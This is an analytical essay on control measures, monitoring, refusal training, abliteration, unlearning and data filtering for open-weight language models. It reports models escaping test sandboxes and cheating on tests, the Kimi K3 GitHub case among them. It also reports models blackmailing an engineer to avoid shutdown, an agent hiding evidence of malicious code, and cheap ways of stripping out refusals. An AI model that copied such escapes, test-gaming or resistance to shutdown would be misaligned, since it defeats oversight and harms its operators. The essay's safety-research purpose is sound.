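An AI agent can cause harm that nobody asked for. If a firm tells its coding agent to fix a program that fails a test, the agent might delete the test, or use a password it found to get into a system it wasn't authorized to use. Checking the user doesn't prevent this, because the user is honest. Control measures instead restrict and supervise the model as though it might not be trustworthy. Somebody has to watch and step in, but the operator can do this instead of the provider, so control measures, unlike account bans, can work offline.

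### What control measures assume

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of control measure, including isolation and monitoring. Isolation leaves the model only a few closely watched channels to the outside. Monitoring uses a second model, the watchdog, to check the first model's inputs and outputs.

Suppose a software company's agent issues a command that would send customer records to an outside address. The program that connects the agent to the company's systems passes the command to the watchdog before running it. The watchdog compares the command with the agent's task and gives it a suspicion score. Commands with low scores run at once, but this one scores high and waits for an engineer to review it. She finds no good reason for the command and ends the session. Her colleagues then search old logs for similar commands, and the developer retrains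 the model and replaces the faulty version everywhere.

This sequence only works if someone sees the agent's actions and can block them in time, which matters most for irreversible actions. Someone must also be able to stop every copy, since copies with the same weights probably share the fault, and to retrain the model and deploy the new version. Whoever runs an agent can watch and block it, but only a provider that hosts all the copies can stop and correct all of them.

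Clymer and colleagues also require the weights to be secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the control measures. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that security, so it can't use control measures to argue that its model is safe wherever it runs. A hospital that keeps its copy on guarded servers can still use control measures to argue that its own deployment is safe.

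The watchdog model can also fail. Clymer and colleagues suggest designing systems so that several models would have to misbehave at once to cause a catastrophe, much as a car with separate brakes on each wheel can still stop if one cable snaps. This protects against independent failures but not against a fault that the agent and its watchdogs share, which is a real possibility if an operator uses copies of one model for both jobs.

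### Reading what the model writes as it works

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The actions show what the agent did, and the reasoning may show why and what it will do next. If a log shows only that an agent deleted a test, the deletion could be harmless tidying. If the agent also wrote that deleting the test was the quickest way to pass, the engineer knows it was not harmless, and a monitor reading the reasoning as it was written could have stopped the deletion.

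*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and that developers' decisions could destroy it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

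The causes lie largely in training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, which are solving problems without writing down the steps and controlling what the written steps contain. Models that predicted text better were also better at solving problems without written steps, and some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could increase a model's control over its written steps, as could training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. It had little to gain from this conclusion, since it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

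How readable a model's reasoning is therefore depends on its weights, and any copy of the weights keeps that readability, although it protects nobody until someone reads the text. An unmodified open model's reasoning stays as readable as it was at release, even if the developer's later models become less readable. However, OpenAI's results suggest that a firm that fine-tunes its copy with reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less informative without noticing.

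### What an operator can see, and what it can't

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can read all of the model's reasoning and inspect its internal states. Tse and colleagues note that some alignment and interpretability research needs this kind of access, which an API alone doesn't provide. A customer of a hosted service may get only a summary of the reasoning. So a company that moves from a hosted model to an open one may be able to supervise its agents more closely.

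| | Provider that hosts the model | Customer of a hosted service | Company running an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Those that pass through its servers | All those in its own systems | All those in its own systems |
| Written reasoning | In full | Whatever the provider shows | In full |
| Internal states | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other organisations' agents | Yes, among its own customers | No | No |
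| Power to stop | Every hosted copy | Its own agents | Its own copies |
| Power to retrain | For every user | Only if the provider sells fine-tuning | Its own copies |

Operators also know what the agent was supposed to do, which a distant provider often has to guess. AISI once gave a model a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, and it triggered an alert from AISI's own network security, which was of an ordinary kind that many companies already have.

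A good monitor takes more work. To count cheating in its tests, AISI revised a monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It still treated the counts as lower bounds. Few clinics or small firms will do this, so a developer that expects operators to supervise its model could publish a tested monitor with the weights and say what the monitor misses. Tse and colleagues ask developers to document whether safety monitoring covers the full reasoning or only the final output, and what risk remains.

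No single operator can see how the model behaves elsewhere. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, a provider that handles a million tasks a day would see it about ten times a day. A clinic that runs 1,000 tasks a month would wait more than eight years on average, and might dismiss the first case as a one-off. Even if the clinic understood the fault and retrained its own copy, every other copy would still have it.

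### Who noticed when Kimi K3 got out

In August 2026 the US company Frontier Security disclosed that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got out of a test environment. Frontier was testing the model's defensive cyber skills in a sandbox built with AISI's free testing software. The sandbox blocked most websites but allowed a few that programmers need for installing software, including the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the Chinese newspaper report *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (每日经济新闻, 2026). The model explored the network, found it could reach GitHub, downloaded the test's public files and read the answers.

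The model's answers were right, so a tester who checked only those would have recorded a success, but Frontier looked at how the model got them. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier's advice to block network access by default and to audit a model's actions as well as its final answer, both of which any operator can do offline.

Other parties would have had trouble noticing. GitHub received what looked like an ordinary download. Moonshot, which declined to comment, could not have seen anything if the model was running on somebody else's machine. Even a provider hosting the model would have needed to know the rules of the test to see anything wrong with fetching a public file. When the model runs offline, an event like this is discovered only if the operator records the agent's actions and somebody reads the record. A company that uses K3 for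 everyday programming might not keep or read such a record.

*Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (衡宇, 2026), another Chinese report, recounts that AISI called Frontier's statements about the sandbox inaccurate and irresponsible. AISI said that users have to configure the software for their own needs and that it publishes guidance on how to do so. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. Whoever was right, a firm that specialises in security had run a sandbox with a way out. A safety case that assumes ordinary operators will contain their agents therefore needs better evidence than published guidance.

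In the test, K3 used a connection that the sandbox had left open, which takes persistence but little skill at breaking in. This doesn't show that K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model", as Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, claimed in The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Frontier's better argument, reported by The Next Web, is that K3 was already free for anyone to download, whereas the American models that had recently escaped from tests were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered for testing.

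Those American models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had gone on to break into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. After OpenAI disclosed its case, Anthropic searched its records of more than 140,000 past cyber evaluations and found incidents of its own. Moonshot can't search the records of everyone who has run K3. If an offline copy of an open model had broken into Hugging Face, investigators would have had to find the operator before asking for the agent's logs, and those logs might not have existed.

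### Does open release make loss of control more likely?

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they can't readily stop or correct it. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of the dangers listed in their framework for open-weight models. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release increases the risk more than closed release does, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models, so it has a stake in this conclusion.

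Known incidents give the position some support, since the most serious ones in the summer of 2026 involved closed models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, mentions an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 that tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and then to hide the evidence. Open weights also let many more researchers study why models misbehave and give careful operators the close view described above.

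But developers of closed models can find incidents in their own logs, while nobody has logs covering every copy of an open model. Offline incidents could therefore be common and still go mostly uncounted, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to how often they happen.

There are also reasons to expect a difference, some of them from the same framework. Its discussion of accidents warns that a flaw in a popular base model, such as an ability to game monitoring, can spread to many applications and make them fail together. A tendency to act against the operator's wishes would spread in the same way. The framework also suspends the release of any model that crosses certain red lines, including loss of control, but it does not address whether release makes that risk harder to contain.

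Testing before release can only partly make up for this. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so dangerous abilities may go undetected until people are using the model. A provider that hosts the model can still observe and correct it at that point.

Open release also removes an obstacle to a model's spread. An agent built on an open model could download the weights, while a closed model would have to get its weights off guarded servers before it could run elsewhere. This matters less than it may seem, because thousands of people may already have the file, and the agent would still need a machine to run it on.

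MacCarthy concludes from the K3 incident that open models can misbehave like closed ones, and that governments should review both. He points to Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's systems during a test, and to Meta's plan to publish the weights of version 1.2. If version 1.2 had the same fault, Meta could not correct every copy.

Tse and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that open release leads to more loss of control. The same weights may be equally likely to misbehave wherever they run, but after release the provider is far less able to notice, stop and correct the misbehavior. A safety case for an open model should therefore assess loss of control directly rather than cite the lack of recorded incidents as evidence that the risk is low.

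### Who is watching in each offline case

The clinic that runs the model unchanged can use nearly every control measure on its own copy. It can isolate the agent, require a person's approval for risky actions, and read the full reasoning. These measures can count in a safety case if the clinic has shown that it uses them, for example through a drill where someone plants a forbidden action and times the response. Whoever writes the case should assume that the clinic will miss rare faults and will learn late, if at all, of faults found elsewhere.

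The firm that fine-tunes carelessly can supervise its model in the same ways, and has more need to, because fine-tuning has changed the model in ways that nobody has tested. Fine-tuning does not change the monitor, but the firm should test the monitor again on the tuned model and check that the visible reasoning still matches what the agent does.

Someone who tampers with a model on purpose may still supervise it. A fraudster, for example, doesn't want his agent to wreck his computer or waste his money. But he has no reason to stop it from harming anyone else, so a safety case should give no credit for this supervision.

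Nobody reads the reasoning of an unsupervised copy or approves its actions. A sandbox set up earlier may still contain the copy, and a cloud company or a victim may eventually cut it off, but the provider can't arrange either. The provider therefore has to rely on what the model can't do or has been trained not to do.

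## Train refusals and values into the model

A developer can train a model to decline certain kinds of requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The developer can also train it more broadly, for example to be honest or to accept being shut down, in the hope that the model will behave well in situations nobody planned for. Both kinds of training change the weights, so they work on any copy without anyone watching the model or stepping in.

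The common claim that such training "survives offline" can mean that an unmodified model behaves as well on a stranger's machine as it did in the developer's tests, or that the model still behaves well after someone has changed its weights. Evidence on unmodified models is mixed. Anyone who sets out to change the weights can remove refusals cheaply, so good test results for the original model are weak evidence of how altered copies will behave.

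### How the training works

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict large amounts of text. Safety training comes later and mostly affects how the model uses that knowledge. The developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations, then usually applies reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the developer prefers.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

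Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ is the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. In other words, fine-tuning adjusts the weights until the wanted answers become likely. If the trainer wants refusals, the model learns to refuse. Nothing in the formula favours safety, though, and whoever holds the weights chooses the answers.

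Developers train values into a model with the same tools but different material. Anthropic has written a constitution of about 20,000 words that describes the character and ethics it wants Claude to have. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the head of Anthropic's work on Claude's personality discusses how the company uses the constitution both in example answers and in reinforcement learning. The company also trains Claude on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* that the model's outputs may not always live up to the document.

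### How far trained values carry

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 models, were placed in fictional dilemmas and sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats with a user. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not carry over to a model that could read a company's email and act on its own. The researchers think that in this role the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs, much of it from science fiction.

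They then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with answers that explain the model's ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
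| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging, because the advice chats look nothing like the tests. The model trained on those chats also did best in a broader automated audit, where training on near-copies of the tests had not helped. Anthropic saw the same difference in released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, and blackmail fell almost to zero. But in unfamiliar situations, that model misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

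A model can therefore score low on a known test and still have a fault that training suppressed only in the situations the developer tested. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the dilemmas does not guarantee that it is safe elsewhere. A reviewer should ask a developer whether it trained on anything resembling the tests it cites.

Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging, and the company has no commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

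The same examples can teach different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the behaviour their developers intended, then fine-tuned them on examples. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Examples that teach a model to decline a risky task therefore don't by themselves determine whether it will decline for the right reason in a case they didn't cover.

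Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found better transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training fixes for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is compatible with Lindsey's assessment, because each fix targeted a failure that researchers could already measure, whereas character training is supposed to cover situations nobody has a benchmark for.

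Offline operators create many such situations because they choose the model's tools, its instructions and often its name. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is one result on an older model, but it is relevant because a firm that builds a product on an open model will probably rename it. A developer that wants to count its model's values as a safeguard offline should at least test them under other names, in other roles and with unfamiliar tools.

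A gap in the training also does more harm offline. Anthropic found the blackmail problem by auditing its own models, worked out the likely cause, and trained later models differently. If the weights of Claude Opus 4 had been public, every copy would still have the fault today, and most people running one would have no reason to suspect it. An operator that did know could perhaps repair its own copy, since each training run by Chen and colleagues' agents took about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and offline that may not happen until it has caused harm.

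### Why refusals come off so easily

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through the company's own service, for less than $0.20. Afterwards the model would carry out nearly any harmful instruction, including kinds that the examples didn't cover. They got similar results with Meta's Llama 2. No more than a hundred examples were needed to undo most of the safety training that developers had done with thousands or millions.

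Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything about explosives or malware. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in 2024 the researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Without that part, models became much more willing to answer.

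Arditi's finding is the scientific basis for abliteration, the editing of weights to remove refusals. A free tool now automates the process and can finish in as little as a few minutes, according to Michigan Public. Abliteration doesn't always remove every refusal. One person who publishes altered models claims that his version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, though in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 complied with all of them once its safeguards were removed. Even a 7.5% refusal rate would do little to stop someone who can rephrase a request and try again.

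Refusals can also disappear while other trained traits remain. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US research consortium on terrorism, told Michigan Public that some abliterated models kept a bubbly, encouraging manner and praised the idea of building a bomb. He worried about the effect on somebody with no other social contact. The friendliness a developer trains into a model can make an altered copy more dangerous to such a person.

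It is less clear how well broader values withstand tampering. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning and even grew. But that round was also meant to make the model harmless, whereas an attacker would be trying to undo the safety training. Since refusals did not survive tampering, a safety case shouldn't assume that a model's values will.

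### Losing safety training by accident

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary public datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which teach a model to follow instructions and contain nothing intended to be harmful. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers than the originals, though the increase was smaller than after deliberate attacks.

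The researchers suggest two causes. The model may forget its earlier safety training as it learns something new. Or, since being helpful and being harmless sometimes conflict, training that rewards only helpfulness may make the model less harmless. Either could happen to a company that believes it is doing everything right. In the researchers' example, a company turns a safe model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never learns that the tutor now answers questions it shouldn't.

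These experiments date from 2023, so their exact numbers can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the problem remains. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed harmless fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour, even in models that are relatively safe as released. Newer ways of teaching values may hold up better, but the evidence for them comes from a developer's own training pipeline, not from thousands of firms fine-tuning models on their own data.

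Hosting helps partly, because a provider that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's data and test the tuned model before anyone uses it. Screening alone is weak. Another set of ten examples in Qi and colleagues' study contained no openly toxic content and still removed most of the models' restraint. Testing the finished model is a better check, and an offline operator can do it too. The developer could make this more likely by publishing its refusal tests and the original model's scores with the weights, so that a firm can rerun the tests after fine-tuning and see whether the scores have dropped.

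### One person's work, many people's copy

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. AI Forensics (2026) put the site's total that month at over 2.9 million models, so about one in 450 had such a tag. That share is hard to interpret because the total includes speech recognisers, image generators and many experiments that nobody uses.

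Counting tags also misses altered models that lack the tag. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, looks for these by tracing how models on Hugging Face descend from one another through copying, fine-tuning, compression and merging. One model it examines probably has no safeguards because its base model never had any and its training data came from datasets whose makers had deliberately removed the safety material. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which examined 8,608 repositories on the site, also found a growing number of models adapted to get round safeguards.

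How easily people can get an altered copy of a model matters more than how many copies exist. A Hugging Face listing from June 2026 showed 437,000 downloads for a single uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4, which took no more skill to download than the original. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that runs altered models for its customers, so they don't need a suitable computer, and that lacks robust identity checks. If a developer estimates that removing its model's refusals would take an expert a week, that delay protects the public only until the first expert uploads the result.

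Hugging Face can slow this spread a little. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found other altered models by the same person still on the site in November. The site's policy bans models designed for attacks, which doesn't necessarily cover models without refusals. The developer of the best-known tool for removing refusals is also working to keep it available if platforms start deleting such models.

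People who download altered copies put themselves at risk. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass between many people, any of whom can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger). A security team that wants a model that won't refuse legitimate work may therefore be safer altering a copy itself than using a stranger's.

### The case for training refusals anyway

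The best reason to train refusals into open models, even though they are so easy to remove, is that most users never try to remove them. Someone who types a threat in anger, a teenager using a homework app or a person in crisis will get the model's default behaviour. Refusals can stop the angry user from going further and may protect the teenager and the person in crisis from harm, even on machines that no provider can monitor.

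The strength of this reply depends partly on how many people run unaltered models. Nobody has counted them, but download figures give a rough idea. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) reports 4.3 million downloads in 30 days for the original versions of 15 notable new models, or about 290,000 each on average. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million a month. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) counts millions of downloads across thousands of altered models, though Orr's company sells AI security and so gains from alarm about them.

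These figures count downloads, not people, and may cover different periods. A company's servers can download the same file hundreds of times, and one download can serve a whole hospital. The figures suggest that the originals are more widely used, but that use of the most popular altered copy is comparable to that of many well-known releases. Running an altered copy is not in itself misuse. The head of one AI security company told Michigan Public that such models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter said that police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

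The reply therefore holds only for people who don't go looking for an altered model, since anyone who does can easily find one by searching for "uncensored". In a safety case, refusals can support the claim that casual and accidental harm will be less common, but they don't limit the worst thing somebody could do with the model.

### Credit in the four offline cases

The clinic that runs the model unchanged keeps all of the model's refusals and whatever values the training produced. A safety case can rely on both to the extent that the developer tested the model in conditions like the clinic's, with similar tools and instructions. It should also allow for jailbreaks and for faults that appear only in untested situations.

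If a firm fine-tunes a model carelessly, the developer's test results don't cover the tuned model. Refusals may be intact, weaker or mostly gone, and the firm won't know which until it tests the tuned model. Without those tests, a safety case should assume that some of the safety training has been lost. If the firm publishes the tuned model, the same uncertainty applies to every copy that others make from it.

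A model's refusals and values should not count as protection against deliberate tampering, at least until someone shows that they withstand it.

Whether trained values still restrain an unsupervised copy depends largely on whether anyone has changed its weights. A forgotten agent with its original weights still has its trained values, and they may be the only thing that keeps it from doing damage. Developers have the least evidence about this situation, because the agent may run for months in circumstances unlike any test. If the model got out by copying itself against its developer's wishes, its values have already failed, and a safety case can't rely on them afterwards.

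## Remove dangerous knowledge: unlearning, tamper resistance and filtered data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge they withhold is still in the weights. If a developer also removed that knowledge, an attacker who stripped out the refusals would get a model that complied with requests for help building a weapon but lacked the information to provide it. How well this protects offline copies depends on how much work it takes to restore the knowledge.

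A developer can try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, train the model to resist attempts to restore that knowledge, or keep the material out of the training data. Acting earlier has generally worked better. Only data filtering has good evidence of withstanding long retraining by an attacker, and that evidence comes mainly from work on biology knowledge in fairly small models.

Many of the studies measure knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not dangerous in itself. A low score therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge as well.

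### Unlearning a finished model

For unlearning, a developer collects a forget set, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, and a retain set of ordinary text. Further training then pushes the model to predict the first badly and the second well. In a simple version, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

L_retain(θ) − λ · L_forget(θ)

where L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts a set of text, and λ sets how much forgetting counts against keeping. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the weights move in whatever direction makes the forget set harder to predict. This tends to damage the model's other abilities, as Glarou and Jaggi note in *DETER* (2026). A popular alternative called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) targets the model's internal activity instead. It steers that activity towards a random pattern when the model reads forget-set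 text and keeps it unchanged for other text.

Retraining a model can undo most of the unlearning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on the biosecurity questions fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, close to guessing, while its general knowledge score dropped by only 1.5 points. They then fine-tuned the model in 26 different ways, by default for 500 steps, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. On average, the biosecurity score went back up to 64.9%.

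Other experiments suggest that the model had kept the knowledge through unlearning, although fine-tuning on biology papers could also have taught it the subject again. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made a small Llama model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 10% or 30% of them, and tested it on the others. It recovered many of them. Even retraining on harmless data restored the target knowledge in most of the unlearned models.

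Testing a model only with prompts can miss knowledge that retraining would bring back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to almost zero. Special prompts, jailbreaks and worked examples failed to recover the knowledge, but retraining raised accuracy to 78.2%.

Retraining can also be quick. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Undoing the unlearning method RMU took 13 million tokens of biology text, while a model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million to catch up. *BLADE* (2026) reports the same weakness in a newer unlearning method, which scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and answer quality but did worse after its developers retrained the model once on the forgotten material.

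*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) points out that unlearning is more useful on a hosted model, because the provider can restrict fine-tuning and watch for suspicious queries. The provider can't do either when the weights run offline.

For the clinic that runs the model unchanged, unlearning is a reasonable extra layer of protection against casual questions, but not a reliable one. Shilov and colleagues cite studies in which jailbreaks or rephrased questions recovered supposedly unlearned information. The firm that fine-tunes carelessly may bring the knowledge back without using any dangerous text, so it should rerun the developer's knowledge tests afterwards. A safety case should not count unlearning as protection against deliberate tampering. An unsupervised copy with its original weights keeps the knowledge hidden, but a thief can retrain a stolen copy like any other.

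### Training the model to resist retraining

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can simulate the fine-tuning before release and train the model to resist it. Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which starts with an ordinary round of unlearning and then runs one training loop inside another.

In the inner loop, the software acts as the attacker. It fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge. In the outer loop, it measures how far the attack succeeded and adjusts the original weights so that similar attacks would achieve less. It then attacks the adjusted model, and repeats the cycle 750 times. The outer loop looks for the weights that minimise

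λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over many attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked copy still does badly on dangerous material, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two λs set the weight of each term. For biosecurity, the weight on resisting attack was four times the weight on keeping abilities.

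The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the researchers rewarded wrong predictions by the attacked copy, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. When they instead rewarded the attacked copy for spreading its guesses over many possible next words, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

The finished models were tested against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them different from those used in training. The table gives WMDP scores in per cent.

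| Subject | Original model | RMU, before attacks | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

After the attacks, TAR's models still scored near 25% on average, which is what guessing would give. They also lost an average of 10.6 points of general knowledge, a large loss for a developer whose users can pick another model. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR resisted some attacks less well, including some that train a small add-on instead of all the weights.

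Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the biosecurity model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using three of the original attacks and the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run. For every attack, the best run raised the score above 60%. An attacker could therefore defeat TAR by trying a few more times.

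Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks had failed. TAR had made the first few training steps so unstable that they could wreck the model before it learned anything. When they used the standard technique of starting with smaller steps, the attack became much more reliable.

Two other results show that the knowledge was still in the weights. Retraining TAR's model only on text that the method was designed to preserve, with no weapons-related material, restored most of its biosecurity score. An earlier version of the model scored above 45% without retraining when testers put each question in the usual chat format and read the full answer. TAR's developers fixed this in the next version, but it became overcautious about harmless biology questions.

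Averages can also make a defence look stronger than it is. By the time of the retest, the TAR paper counted 28 attackers, but 20 of them used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different settings. An average over 28 attempts is a poor measure of security if an attacker needs only one to work. Qi and colleagues compare testing such defences with rating safes, where TL-15 means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A safety case could likewise state which attacks the developer tried and how long the model withstood them.

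TAR has also done poorly in later tests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the tests on 21 open-weight models that the University of Waterloo publicised. These tests measured whether models would comply with harmful requests, so they provide more evidence about refusals than about knowledge. TAR's published model reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from about 45% to 18%. When the researchers applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two. None of the seven defences they built withstood full-strength attacks.

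Some of the defences did better against weak attacks. When the attack used at most 64 training steps and only 2% of the data was harmful, a tuned version of the Booster defence cut one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and a tuned version of TAR cut another model's from 0.39 to 0.22. A firm that fine-tunes a model on support transcripts containing a few bad examples might do about this much damage by accident, so tamper-resistant training could become useful for preventing accidental damage even if it never stops an expert.

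The clinic gains little from tamper-resistance training because nobody there retrains the model, and the training may make the model less capable. Nor does it make a forgotten agent safer if nobody retrains it. The careless firm might benefit, but a safety case would need tests on the kind of data such firms use. Nothing published so far justifies relying on this training to stop someone who tampers on purpose, or to make an unsupervised copy safe in that person's hands.

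### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of filtering. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that builds open models), AISI and Oxford, trained models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, so that any difference between the models would come from the missing text.

The full filter has two stages. First, a simple program searches each document for technical terms from a list the team compiled by running a language model over 24,453 scientific papers. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a separate small language model, which the team trained for this task, classifies each remaining document by whether it is about the unwanted subject. This stage should remove a paper on changing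 a virus's host range but might keep a history of smallpox hospitals. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The team used the classifier in only one version of the filter, and only for the last stage of training, when the model sees a smaller amount of higher-quality text. Their stronger filter didn't use the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, about 8.4% of the main training data. This removed a lot of harmless biology but made it less likely that something dangerous would get through.

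Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team then removed WMDP questions that a model could answer by guesswork. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the original biology questions. On a harder version of the test, where the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

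The filtered models were then fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related papers. They resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those safeguards but didn't raise the filtered models' biothreat scores.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which someone could rent for perhaps a hundred dollars. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and their accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to collect. But their attack used published papers, and nobody knows how carefully an attacker would have to choose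 them.

### When the missing facts are in the prompt

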